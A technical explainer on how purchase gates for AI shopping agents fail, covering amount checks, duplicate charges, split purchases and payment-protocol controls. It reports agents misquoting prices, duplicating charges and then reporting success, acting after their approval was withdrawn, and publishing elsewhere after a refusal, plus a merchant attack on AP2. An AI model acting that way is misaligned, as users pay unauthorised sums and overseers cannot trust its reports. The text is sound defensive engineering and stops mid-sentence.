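The issuer usually sees the merchant, the amount and the currency, but not the contents of the cart. However, PayPal passes an order's line items to the card processor if the merchant's account is set up for Level 3 processing, the most detailed tier of card data. Each line must have a name and a quantity, but the SKU is optional, so even this data may not identify the variant.

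The issuer applies card controls outside the agent's software, so a bug in the gate cannot switch them off. If a card were limited to $90 at electronics stores, the issuer would still decline the $480 keyboard even if the gate failed completely, but it would approve the $70 one.

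## Amount checks that are missing or compare the wrong number

An exact item match doesn't limit what the user pays. Suppose S-7 lists the K-220 at $844, perhaps because someone mistyped the price. Shipping still costs $6, so an order for one K-220 comes to $850. The item, seller and quantity all match the grant, so only a check on the amount can stop the order.

The amount check compares the order's total with the $90 cap. A developer can leave it out, give it the wrong number or write it so that an invalid value passes. In each row of this table, the item is correct, but the amount check is missing or fails to stop the order.

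| Defect | What the gate tests | What the user pays |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | Nothing | $850 for one K-220 |
| Amount stated by the model | Is 85 at most 90? | $850 for one K-220 |
| Unit price | Is 79 at most 90? | $796 for ten K-220s, including shipping |
| Mixed units | Is 850 at most 9000? | $850 for one K-220 |
| Invalid value | Does "not a number" exceed 90? | $850 for one K-220 |

### No comparison

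A seller can change the price of an item without changing its item number, but developers may omit the comparison because the item seems to determine the price. In other systems, the software stores the cap and displays it on the approval screen, but the gate never reads it. The user and anyone who reviews the grant still see "at most $90". Ordinary tests do not expose the omission, because a correct gate would also allow the K-220 at $85.

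A gate that has an amount check can still skip it. ScopeGate, the gate that Mellafe Zuvic designed, compares an amount with a ceiling only if the operator's policy marks the tool as one that moves money and names the argument that holds the amount. ScopeGate denies every call to a tool that the operator forgot to list, but if the operator lists the tool and forgets the mark, it allows any amount. A safer policy format would require each entry to state either a ceiling or that the tool cannot spend money.

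The cap can be missing too. Many programs treat an empty limit as no limit, so if the user's $90 cap isn't recorded, they would authorize any price. A purchase gate should deny the call when the cap is missing.

### The amount that the model states

In the keyboard example, the model's call to *place order* includes a total of 85. A gate that compares this number with the cap allows the order. But the shop ignores the model's number, which may be out of date. It looks up its own price and charges $850.

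The right amount to check depends on the tool. In a refund or a bank transfer, the amount in the call is the amount that moves, so ScopeGate can correctly read it from there. In a shop order, the seller's system determines the charge, so a developer who copied the refund check into a shopping agent would be comparing the cap with a number that has no effect on the payment.

An agent can charge a customer a very different amount from the one it quoted, as happened with an airline booking in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, reviewed conversations that the benchmark had scored as successes. In one, a simulated customer asked Mistral-Large-3 to upgrade a ticket from basic economy to economy. The model gave the old price as $131, estimated the economy fare at $200 without looking it up, and quoted a difference of $69. The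 customer agreed to pay $69 from a gift card. The model then changed the booking to flights that cost $340, and the system charged the gift card $209.

The benchmark gave the conversation full marks because the final booking matched the expected one and the task had no requirement for what the model told the customer about the price.

The whole $140 error appears to come from the model's guess at the new fare. The charge of $209 equals $340 minus $131, so the system apparently started from $131. Cao and colleagues instead attribute the error partly to a false starting price, because the booking record showed a payment of $161 rather than $131.

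The call that changed the booking specified a cabin and a payment method but no amount, so a gate that read only the call could not have checked the price against the agreed $69. The gate would have needed to get the price from the airline's system before the change, and could then have denied the upgrade at $209.

Models differ greatly in how accurately they report such data. In the airline tasks, GPT-5's statements agreed with the data from its tools in 99% of conversations, compared with 45% for Mistral-Large-3. GPT-5 also judged the conversations, including its own, although Cao and colleagues confirmed more than 93% of the flagged airline successes by hand. Newer models probably misquote prices less often, but the gate exists to catch the model's mistakes, so it should not depend on a number the model supplies.

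The cap can also come from the wrong source. Aviv and colleagues demonstrate this in an attack on AP2, Google's payment protocol. A merchant's tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 for a camera, which goes above the user's limit, and the shopping agent copies the range into the proposed grant. A second agent, which should alert the user to such changes, accepts the merchant's explanation, and the user approves the grant. The merchant then presents a checkout for $80, which is within the grant's maximum.

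A gate would correctly find that $80 does not exceed $80, but both numbers came from the seller. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum and reject any maximum above the user's limit. This requires the software to store the user's limit where a seller's quote cannot overwrite it.

### The price of one unit

Shops list prices per unit, so a developer may compare the listed price with the cap. The $79 K-220 then passes the check no matter how many the agent orders. Ten cost $790, or $796 with shipping.

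A working quantity check would stop this order, because the grant allows only one keyboard, but it would not fix the amount check. One K-220 with $25 express shipping costs $104, and the gate still compares the $79 price with the $90 limit. Multiplying the price by the quantity would not fix this, because the result leaves out shipping, tax and fees.

Stripe's grocery example includes a sample checkout with several amounts that a developer could confuse. The order has two cartons of milk at $4.49 each and two boxes of eggs at $4.87 each. Delivery costs $4.99 and tax is $0.13. Suppose the household had set a limit of $20 for the order:

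| Number in the checkout | Amount | Within $20? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest unit price | $4.87 | Yes |
| Highest line total | $9.74 | Yes |
| Subtotal | $18.72 | Yes |
| Total | $23.84 | No |

Only the last number, the total, exceeds the limit. The subtotal is the easiest to mistake for it, because it already includes the quantities and leaves out only delivery and tax. A test order with free delivery and no tax would not reveal the mistake, because its subtotal and total would be equal.

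Models also confuse unit prices with totals. In another conversation that Cao and colleagues reviewed, a customer wanted to upgrade three passengers to business class for less than $1,000 extra. Mistral-Large-3 added up one passenger's fares, got $1,197, and presented that as the price for all three. The true price was $3,591. Since the customer had already paid $1,671, the upgrade would have cost another $1,920.

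The model quoted an extra cost of $474, the difference between $1,671 and $1,197, but even by the model's own figures this should have been a refund. The customer accepted, but the conversation ended before the model changed the booking. A gate that checked the quoted $474 against the $1,000 limit would have passed it.

### Dollars, cents and tokens

Payment software often stores money as a whole number of cents to avoid rounding errors, because computers usually represent decimal fractions in binary, which cannot hold most amounts exactly. A cap of $90 is then stored as 9000. If the total of an $850 order arrives in dollars, the gate compares 850 with 9000 and allows the order, so the cap is effectively $9,000.

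The opposite mistake, with the total in cents and the cap in dollars, is less harmful. The gate compares 8500 with 90 and denies an order the user authorized, so the developer would notice on the first attempt. The mistake that raises the cap a hundredfold never blocks a legitimate order, so developers are more likely to miss it in testing.

Dollars and cents tend to appear together where the model's output enters the payment software. A model that reads "$85" on a page will naturally write 85, but Stripe's sample checkout records $23.84 as 2384, and the camera grant in the attack on AP2 records $50 to $80 as 5000 to 8000.

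Mixing up units causes larger errors with digital currencies. x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services with digital tokens, expresses amounts in a token's smallest unit. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the number 1000 stands for 0.001 USDC, a token worth about one dollar. A $90 cap in the same units is 90,000,000. A gate that compared that number with a total in cents would allow purchases up to $900,000.

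*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026), an analysis of agent payments from cryptocurrency wallets, concludes that software cannot check a limit in ordinary currency against a wallet's payment instruction. It recommends recording the limit in the token's smallest units, along with the token and the blockchain it runs on. The number alone is ambiguous because tokens can have different numbers of decimal places.

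Ordinary currencies have a milder form of the same problem. The Japanese yen has no smaller unit in everyday use, and payment systems commonly record it in whole yen. Code that multiplies every cap by 100 would turn a limit of 9,000 yen into 900,000 yen.

Putting the unit in the field name, as in *cap_cents*, makes a mismatch easier to see in the code. A stronger remedy is a data type that holds the amount and currency together and raises an error when a program compares amounts in different units. The gate can then treat the error as a denial.

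### Values that are not valid amounts

"Deny if the total exceeds the cap" and "allow if the total is at most the cap" give the same answer for ordinary numbers but different answers for NaN ("not a number").

NaN is a special value that computers use for undefined results, such as infinity minus infinity. Under the standard rules for decimal arithmetic on computers, NaN is not greater than, less than or equal to any number, so checking whether it is greater than 90 or less than 90 returns "false" in both cases. NaN can reach a gate through a tool call. Tool calls commonly use the JSON data format, which does not permit NaN, but Python's standard JSON reader accepts it by default.

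```
# Allows anything it cannot show to be too high
def amount_ok(total, cap):
    if total > cap:
        return False
    return True

# Allows only what it can show to be within the cap
def amount_ok(total, cap):
    return isfinite(total) and 0 <= total <= cap
```

If the total is NaN and the cap is 90, the first function checks whether NaN is greater than 90. That comparison is false, so the function skips the denial and allows the order. The second function checks whether the total is finite and denies the order because NaN is not.

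The range test alone would also reject NaN, because "0 is at most NaN" is false. The test for finite numbers rejects infinity, which would otherwise pass if someone had stored an infinite cap to mean "no limit".

| Total, with a cap of 90 | Deny if the total exceeds the cap | Allow only if finite and between zero and the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | Allows | Allows |
| 850 | Denies | Denies |
| NaN | Allows (wrong) | Denies |
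| −850 | Allows (wrong) | Denies |

A card processor would probably reject a payment of NaN as malformed. The defect is more dangerous when the shop sets the charge itself, because the order can go through at $850 while the gate checks a value the shop never uses.

An early prototype of ScopeGate made this mistake, using a simple comparison that let NaN through. Mellafe Zuvic found the defect with a set of 48 attempted bypasses and replaced the comparison with an affirmative range check like the second function. ScopeGate now also denies infinities, non-numeric values, and *true* and *false*, which Python otherwise treats as 1 and 0. None of the 48 attempts gets past the current version, though Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the attempts and the gate.

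A missing total behaves differently across programming languages. In JavaScript, comparing an undefined value with 90 gives "false", so the first rule allows the order. In Python, comparing an empty value with 90 raises an error, and the outcome depends on whether the surrounding code treats errors as denials. Some programs replace a missing number with zero before the check, and zero passes both rules because it is finite and within the cap. The gate therefore has to reject a missing total before other code can fill it in.

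Negative amounts are a familiar weakness in ordinary software. MITRE's *CWE-839*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, covers checks that enforce a maximum but no minimum. In its banking example, the code limits withdrawals to less than $350. A withdrawal of −$500 passes, and subtracting it from the balance adds $500 to the account. MITRE also describes a shopping cart that limits an order to ten items but accepts an order for −3, which could produce a credit.

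*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library that had the same flaw. The library restricts which tools an agent can use at each stage of a conversation and gives the agent a budget of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), tool calls and dollars. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, so an agent with $90 could give another agent an allowance of −$50 and end up with $140.

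In the same version, the code that ran the agents also did not check whether the dollar budget was exhausted, so a run could continue after the money was gone. Version 0.0.4 fixed both defects. It requires all amounts to be finite and non-negative, and it stops a run when any limited amount reaches zero.

Concordat's dollar budget appears to cover the cost of running models, not purchases, but a purchase budget with the same code would fail the same way. The library also has a useful rule for missing limits, which stops the second agent from having an unlimited dollar budget if the first has a dollar limit.

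### Web shops that did not check the payment

Online shops made a similar mistake before AI agents existed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *How to Shop for Free Online*, examined shops that sent customers to an outside service, such as PayPal, to pay. One of the programs they tested was NopCommerce, a popular open-source program for running a shop. Its checkout with PayPal's basic payment service worked as follows:

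1. The shop recorded the order and its price, and marked the order as pending.
2. It sent the customer's browser to PayPal, with the order number and price in the web address.
3. The customer paid, and PayPal gave the browser a transaction number to take back to the shop.
4. The shop used this number to request the payment details directly from PayPal.
5. It found the order number in the details and marked the order as paid.

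The customer could change the price in the web address at the second step. PayPal's reply at the fourth step included the amount the customer had paid, but NopCommerce never compared it with the price. In a test shop, the researchers paid $1.76 for an item that cost $17.76, and the shop's invoice showed a payment of $17.76.

The attack also worked on a real shop, where the researchers bought a DVD for less than its price and later paid the difference. They placed at least eight orders on real shops while testing this and related flaws. Only one shop noticed a problem. It wrote to ask for the remaining $9.74 because it had received only $17.41 of the $27.15 due. The researchers suspected someone there had spotted the shortfall by chance, since the order number was only 175. All the affected companies fixed the flaws.

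Signatures did not always prevent such attacks. The electronics retailer JR.com accepted payments through Amazon, which let sellers create signed checkout buttons for their products. The signature protected the price from later changes but did not guarantee that it was correct. The researchers created a button for a JR.com product at a price they chose. Amazon signed it, and JR.com accepted the payment without checking the price again.

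In these cases the shop lost money because the customer paid too little, whereas in an agent's purchase the risk is that the user pays too much. Either way, a program has to compare the amount the payment service charges with the amount someone agreed to.

Newer payment systems for agents, such as x402, still need to check the amount. An x402 seller can rely on a facilitator, a company that checks whether a payment meets the seller's terms, including the amount. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which together handled 99% of x402 transactions, and found that each broke at least one of eight security rules. Not every violation concerned the amount, because the rules also cover expired payments and transaction fees, among other things.

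### The final charged total

The gate should compare the cap with the final charged total, taken from the seller's or the payment system's record. Stripe similarly advises evaluating the final checkout rather than an estimate in its grocery example. At final checkout, the shop has already applied the quantities, the chosen delivery option and the tax.

The gate's own code should fetch this record. If the model reads the checkout and copies the total into a tool call, the number is once again one that the model stated. For a shop that supplies totals in cents, the amount check could look like this:

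```
checkout = shop.get_checkout(call.checkout_id)   # fetched by the gate
total = checkout.total_cents

amount_ok = (
    checkout.currency == grant.currency
    and type(total) is int
    and 0 <= total <= grant.cap_cents
)
```

The second condition accepts only whole numbers, which rules out NaN, infinity, text and missing values. It also rejects *true* and *false*, because Python gives them a separate type. The K-220 passes at its normal price because the total, 8500, is at most 9000. At $850 the total is 85000, so the gate denies the order.

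The item, seller and quantity should come from the same checkout as the total. Otherwise, the model could combine the price of one order with the contents of another.

The payment tool then has to pay the total that the gate checked. If it takes a new amount from the model or fetches the price from the shop again, the payment is no longer the one the gate approved. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment service that creates and approves every payment command itself. An agent can ask the service to carry out an approved command but cannot create a new one.

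Some sellers cannot give a final total in advance. A grocer may weigh the vegetables after the order, or a shop may add a fee when it ships the goods. In these cases the gate can approve only a maximum, and the payment system has to enforce it when the charge arrives. Stripe describes virtual cards with a capped amount for this kind of limited authority. If the K-220 order came to $85 at checkout and S-7 later added a $12 fee, a card capped at $90 would decline the $97 charge.

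## Grants that are reused, split or out of date

A gate can check the right item and total on every call and still let the user pay too much. Each check covers one call at one moment, so it cannot detect that the agent has already used the grant or that the price rose after the check.

| What happens | What the gate tests | What the user pays |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys the K-220 twice on a one-use grant | Is 85 at most 90? (twice) | $170 |
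| The agent makes a $240 purchase as three $80 payments, with a limit of $90 per payment | Is 80 at most 90? (three times) | $240 |
| The seller adds $20 to the price after the gate approves the order | Is 85 at most 90? | $105 |

The gate can stop the repeated and split purchases only if it has a record of what the agent has already bought, and it has to check later to stop the overcharge.

### Two purchases on a one-use grant

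Suppose the agent orders the K-220 and the shop charges $85, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent gets a timeout, which doesn't show whether the order went through, so it orders again. The second call has the right item, seller, quantity and total, so a gate that doesn't count how many times a grant has been used allows it.

Single-use tokens are not enough to prevent this. In such a system, the software issues a token for each approved order, and the payment tool rejects any token it has already accepted. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who confirms one $500 transfer. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost and the agent submits an equivalent request. The software issues a fresh token for it, and another $500 leaves the account, although the user confirmed only one transfer. Xu and colleagues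 call this semantic replay, meaning that the software uses an authorization more often than the user allowed, even if it never reuses a token.

In the same study, models from three families proposed an equivalent call again in 39.8% of 10,152 runs with uncertain outcomes. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement and 46% after a timeout. Retrying can be sensible because the first attempt may have failed, but software that tracked only token identifiers issued a new token for all 4,036 repeats.

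The remedy, called CapLease, keeps a lasting record for each combination of an action and a user's confirmation. A repeated request leads back to the existing record instead of creating a new permission. For a single purchase, the record moves through three states:

1. **Issued.** The user has confirmed the purchase, and the agent may place the order.
2. **Prepared.** The software has assigned the permission to one order and created a key for it. No other order can use the permission.
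3. **Committed.** The shop has returned a receipt with the same key.

If the connection fails while the record is in the prepared state, the software retries the same order with the same key. In the tests, CapLease issued no extra permissions and caused no duplicate effects, as long as the receiving service recognized the key. An ordinary server database with the same records worked equally well, so the protection comes from the record rather than the token's design.

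The software also has to recognize two calls as the same action when they are written differently, for example when one gives the total as 85 and the other as 85.00. Converting calls to a standard form cut the share of equivalent calls that the software missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. A one-use grant makes this easier, because the gate can count uses of the grant without comparing calls.

### Idempotency keys

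The key in the prepared state is an idempotency key, which the software sends with the order. If the payment service receives the same key again, it returns the original result instead of charging the card again. Stripe rejects a repeated key if the other values have changed, so a retry cannot turn into an order for something else.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services, including billing, and told the models to perform each action exactly once. When an action had succeeded but its acknowledgement was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs. They usually looked up the result before retrying.

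Looking up the charge does not help if the first request is still on its way. The model finds no charge and sends another request, and both go through. The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs. Waiting longer before the lookup was a poor substitute for keys. When delays could last up to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

In a comparison of four models, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% when every action accepted a key. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to it.

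The gate, rather than the model, should therefore create the key. For the keyboard, it could use the grant's identifier, since that grant allows only one purchase. A grant that allows several purchases needs a different key for each. Developers should also look for automatic retries in the software between the model and the shop. In Li's tests, such retries raised the duplicate rate to about 50% because they repeated requests without reporting this to the model.

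The agent may not tell users about a duplicate. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

Payment services eventually delete old keys. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that a draft IETF standard lets each service decide how long to keep them. If the service keeps keys for 12 hours and the agent retries after 20, the service treats the retry as a new purchase. The keyboard grant lasts 24 hours, so it would still be valid for the second charge. The gate needs to keep its own record of uses for at least as long as the grant is valid.

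### Checking and charging as one step

A count of uses can still fail if the gate reads it and updates it separately:

```
# Unsafe: two calls can both read uses = 0
if grant.uses < 1:
    pay(order)
    grant.uses += 1
```

If two calls arrive together, both can read a count of zero and pay before either updates it. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a shared daily budget of 10 when two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. Each transfer alone would bring the total to 10, so both pass the check and the team spends 11. The transfers come from different accounts, so a database that checks only for conflicting changes to an account would find none.

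The gate has to check the grant and claim it in one indivisible operation. Many databases can do this with a conditional update:

```
UPDATE grants SET state = 'reserved'
WHERE id = 'G-1' AND state = 'unused' AND expires_at > now()
```

The database changes the state for the first call. The other call then finds no unused grant, and the gate denies it.

The payment service usually has its own database, so the gate cannot include the charge in this operation. Instead, it reserves the money, sends the payment and then records the result, much as a card hold sets money aside before the final charge. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule for a budget B:

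reserved + committed ≤ B

If every reservation follows this rule and every payment needs a reservation, recorded spending cannot exceed B, however many agents share the budget. This also holds for retries, as long as each one stays within its original reservation.

When a payment's outcome is unknown, the gate should keep the reservation until the outcome is known, because the payment may already have gone through. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes an authorization for two payments that results in three, although each step looked correct on its own.

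This caution can block legitimate purchases. In an example from Nandi and colleagues, part of a system claims a $300 allowance from a $500 travel budget. The $300 stays reserved even after the system retires the allowance, because some of it may be spent. A $250 hotel booking would then fail even if the whole $500 were still in the account. Their system cannot automatically recover the unused money.

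### A large purchase split into small ones

Suppose the user gives the agent standing permission to buy office equipment from S-7, up to $90 per payment. The agent proposes three $80 headsets in one order, and the gate denies it because the total is $240. The agent then orders the headsets one at a time, and the gate allows all three orders.

Whether this is a wrong allow depends on the grant. If the user authorized any number of purchases up to $90 each, the gate is right. If the user authorized $90 a week in total, the grant needs a cumulative limit and the gate needs a running total:

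already spent + reserved + this payment ≤ cumulative limit

The first headset brings the total to $80, so the gate allows it. The second would bring it to $160, so the gate denies it. A user may want both limits, for example $90 per payment and $200 a week.

The period needs a precise definition. With a daily limit of $90 that resets at midnight, an agent could spend $80 at 11:59 p.m. and another $80 two minutes later. A rolling total for the previous 24 hours would count both payments. The gate also needs a trustworthy clock, so Peng and Wu's design takes the time from the system that keeps the spending record, not from whoever makes the request.

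Several agents can also split a purchase without any of them exceeding its own limit. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of 10 and each spend 6. If each agent tracks only its own spending, neither can detect that the total is 12. A shared ledger fixes this. Separate quotas of 5 each also fix it and are simpler, but they prevent one agent from using what the other leaves unspent.

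New grants can also reset the total. If the software creates a fresh $90 grant for each task, an agent that divides a job into three tasks can spend $270. *Access Control for Agentic AI* therefore recommends limiting each user's spending across all tasks, as well as the spending on each task.

### Prices and limits that change after approval

A running total does not help if the facts change between the check and the charge. If the payment tool can charge only the $85 that the gate approved, a late $20 price rise makes the payment fail instead of raising the bill. But the user might also change the permission while the agent is still at the checkout, by cancelling the keyboard purchase or lowering the cap to $80.

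*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a company authorizes an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During the negotiation, which takes several days, a manager realizes that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit, and the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The report recommends that the agent confirm its authority immediately before committing, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period.

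When a purchase has to wait for a person's approval, the facts have more time to change. For example, another purchase may use up the budget. Peng and Wu's system can either reserve the money during the wait or check the budget again afterwards. Reserving the money keeps the approval valid but makes that money unavailable for other purchases. If the system checks again instead, a purchase may be refused just after the person has approved it.

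Santos-Grueiro proposes a general rule called commit-time authorization. When a service makes a change, at least one complete and current justification must cover that exact change. For the keyboard, the grant must still be valid, the order must match it, the facts behind the approval must still hold, any required earlier steps must be complete, and nobody can have cancelled the task. The software can check all this earlier to reject bad orders quickly, but it must check again in the same operation that makes the change.

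### Evidence for checking at the last moment

In released products, some approvals have been too narrow for what the software did, and others have gone out of date. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws that vendors had fixed in the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In the 12 mentioned earlier, the approval never covered the action. Cursor, for instance, asked users to approve a command without showing its arguments.

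In the other five, the approval still applied after something had changed. For example, if a user approved a script in OpenClaw, the program would run it even if someone had since rewritten the file. These flaws involved commands and files, not purchases, and 13 of the 17 were in OpenClaw, so they are not evidence of how common such failures are.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice when their authority changes. Five models worked on 18 tasks, and their instructions allowed them to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. During the task, the approval or one of those conditions changed. Some runs gave the model no signal, some a notice, and some a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task without valid authority.

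| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's security filter refused some of the tasks. Without a signal, the models had no way to discover some of the changes, so some of the failures were unavoidable. But in the 14 runs where rereading the data would have revealed the change, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without authority in 8 and Sonnet in 9. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs.

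A model that always checks for approval can still make an unauthorized change, because the user may withdraw approval between the check and the change. A service can prevent this by checking approval as part of the change. In a scripted test of three systems, services that did this refused all 12 unauthorized changes and allowed all 12 authorized ones. A separate check of the data just before the change let nine of the unauthorized ones through.

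The rule also worked with existing agent software. LangChain's standard approval process carried out 28 changes after the approval had become invalid, and the protected version refused all 28 in matching runs. In one case, a person approved two changes to the same version of a support ticket. The first change created a new version, so the approval for the second was out of date, but LangChain made both. Two purchases that a user approves against the same remaining $90 would have the same problem.

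An agent can continue its task after a refusal. In a test with OpenHands, a program for coding agents, the three strongest models tried to publish code after losing permission to release it to users. The protected service refused, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent then followed a suggestion in its instructions and published to a test site for which it had separate permission.

Santos-Grueiro's system added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check, compared with a simpler authorizer that enforced the same policy. It added less than 1 millisecond to the whole process, which took about 50 milliseconds.

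A single operation cannot cover two services with separate databases. If one service holds the user's approval and another places the order, the approval service can issue a single-use reservation for that exact order, with a short expiry. The ordering service uses up the reservation as it places the order. If the user cancels after the reservation is issued, the order can still succeed until the reservation expires. A shorter expiry reduces this risk but makes more legitimate orders fail.

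### Combining pieces of two approvals

A user may have several valid grants at once. Suppose one allows a K-220 for up to $90 and another allows a monitor for up to $300. The agent proposes a K-220 for $250. A gate that searches all the grants separately for each field finds the item in one grant and a high enough cap in the other:

```
# Wrong: the item and the cap can come from different grants
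allowed = (any(order.item == g.item for g in grants)
           and any(order.total <= g.cap for g in grants))

# Right: one grant must cover both
allowed = any(order.item == g.item and order.total <= g.cap
              for g in grants)
```

The first version allows the $250 keyboard, although the user never approved it. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and current, so checking signatures and expiry dates would not prevent this. The second version denies the order because no single grant covers it.

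Santos-Grueiro describes a version of this problem that depends on time. Approval 3 applies to version 7 of a ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and someone issues approval 4 for that version but later withdraws it. Approval 3 was never withdrawn, so a careless check could combine its valid status with the version number from approval 4 and wrongly allow a change to version 8, which neither approval permits. The remedy is to label every piece of evidence with its approval and reject any combination of evidence from different approvals. This failure appears only in cases Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in the 17 advisories, but it would be an easy mistake to make in a gate that stores its fields in separate tables.

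### Whether a retry needs new consent

It is not obvious whether a failed attempt should use up a single-use grant. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policy into a gate that can block an agent's calls. In one of the paper's airline tests, a user confirmed a booking, but the first call failed because of a data-format error. The agent retried without telling the user. The gate blocked the retry because the failed attempt had used up the confirmation, and the agent apologized and transferred the user to a human.

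Yu and colleagues defend this result. They regard a retry after a failure as a new authorization event, because an agent that keeps retrying on its own could drift away from what the user approved. But when they replayed the airline and retail rules on recorded conversations that the benchmark had scored as successes, the rules would have refused five of the six calls to the worst-affected tool, mainly because earlier actions had used up the confirmation.

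Xu and colleagues take the opposite view. In their system, a retry with the same key continues the original authorization, so the user doesn't have to confirm again. The record fixes the action and its details, which prevents the drift that worries Yu and colleagues. The receiving service must recognize the key, or the retry could cause a second charge.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) takes a position between the two. It allows one replacement attempt, but only after confirming that the first attempt had no effect and cannot take effect later. The airline booking might qualify, because the booking tool had rejected the call as invalid. The system would not allow a replacement after a timeout alone, because the order could still go through.

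Asking the user again after every failed purchase seems unnecessary when the grant is complete. If the K-220 order fails and the shop accepts idempotency keys, the gate can allow the same order with the same key while the grant is valid. If the new order exceeds the grant, the agent needs new consent. If the shop does not accept keys and the first order's outcome is unknown, the agent should find out that outcome before ordering again, even if the user has already agreed to a retry.

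## What payment protocols and card controls enforce

All the defects described so far are in code that the agent's developer writes. Payment companies run separate checks on their own computers, so they can still refuse an order that a faulty gate has allowed. Which orders they refuse depends on the data they receive and the limits someone has set.

AP2, Google's payment protocol, puts the user's limits into signed records called mandates. *Payment Mandate* and *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* define their fields. Stripe's shared payment tokens let a seller charge a customer's saved payment method up to a maximum, and *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* lists what a token can contain. Stripe also issues cards with limits, which *Issuing spending controls* describes. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers payment sessions in AgentCore, its service for running agents. *PaymentSession*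 lists the fields of these sessions.

| Control | Item | Seller | Amount of one payment | Currency | Total over time | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandates signed in advance | Optional list of item IDs | Optional list | Optional range | Required with a range | Optional budget | Recommended |
| Stripe shared payment token | No field | Optional | Required maximum | Required | No limit across tokens | Optional |
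| Stripe card controls | No field | Optional category, country or merchant ID | Optional limit | Set for the card | Optional, for example monthly | Short-lived cards available |
| AWS payment session | No field | No field | No separate limit | Set with the budget | Optional budget for the session | Required |

Only AP2 has a field for the item. An optional limit protects the user only if the agent's software sets it, so a bug in that software can also remove this protection outside the agent.

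### Stripe's tokens and cards

To buy the K-220 for $85, the agent's software could ask Stripe for a token that lets S-7 charge up to that amount in US dollars within 24 hours. S-7 never receives the card number, and it cannot use the token to charge $105. The agent can revoke the token any time before the payment.

In Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum to the order's total, so the limit depends on the order rather than the grant. If a faulty gate allows the $480 keyboard, the software will request a token for $486, and Stripe will honor it. A developer could instead set the maximum to the user's $90 cap, which would block the $480 keyboard but let S-7 charge $5 more than the agreed price for the K-220.

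Stripe requires a section for the seller's details, but both fields in it are optional. One can hold a cart's identifier, but the token has no field for the cart's contents, so it doesn't give Stripe a list of authorized items to compare with the order.

Card limits work with shops that do not use Stripe. Stripe's *Adding payments to your LLM agentic workflows* describes a traveler choosing between flights at $250 and $300. After the traveler picks one, the software creates a virtual card with the flight's price as its lifetime limit. Stripe's sample code sets no other restriction, so a card created for the $300 flight would also pay for the $250 one.

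A developer can restrict the card by merchant category or country. Restrictions by merchant ID, which could limit the card to S-7, are still in private preview. Stripe can also let the developer's system approve or decline each charge as it arrives. The gate can then compare the amount again, using the actual charge instead of a quote.

### AWS payment sessions and x402

AWS launched AgentCore's payment feature as a preview with Stripe and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, according to TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase*. Agents use it to buy digital services while they work, such as web content or access to another company's software. Because an agent may make many small purchases, limiting total spending is more practical than asking the user to approve each one.

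AWS's *Create a payment session* shows a 60-minute session with a $100 budget. Once the time or the budget runs out, AgentCore denies further payments. The guide does not explain what happens to a $20 payment when only $10 remains, so developers should test that case.

AWS requires a session to have an expiry but not a budget. The only limit in AWS's *SessionLimits* is the maximum spend for the whole session, so a developer who wants to restrict the agent to one seller, or to $5 per payment, has to write that check. The budget applies to the session rather than the user, so an agent that opens a second session gets a second budget.

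AgentCore pays through x402, a protocol for paying with digital tokens. When an agent requests something that costs money, the server responds with HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", and the agent's software then arranges the payment. The facilitators that check x402 payments have the seller's terms but not the user's grant.

x402 has no row in the table because it carries individual payments, and the user's limits have to come from somewhere else. Suppose a user expects an article to cost 10 cents and the server asks for $5. A $100 session would allow the payment. AP2 includes a sample that pays through x402, so developers can also combine x402 with a signed mandate.

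### How AP2 links a payment to an order

AP2 lets an agent buy something while the user is away. For the K-220, the purchase would work as follows:

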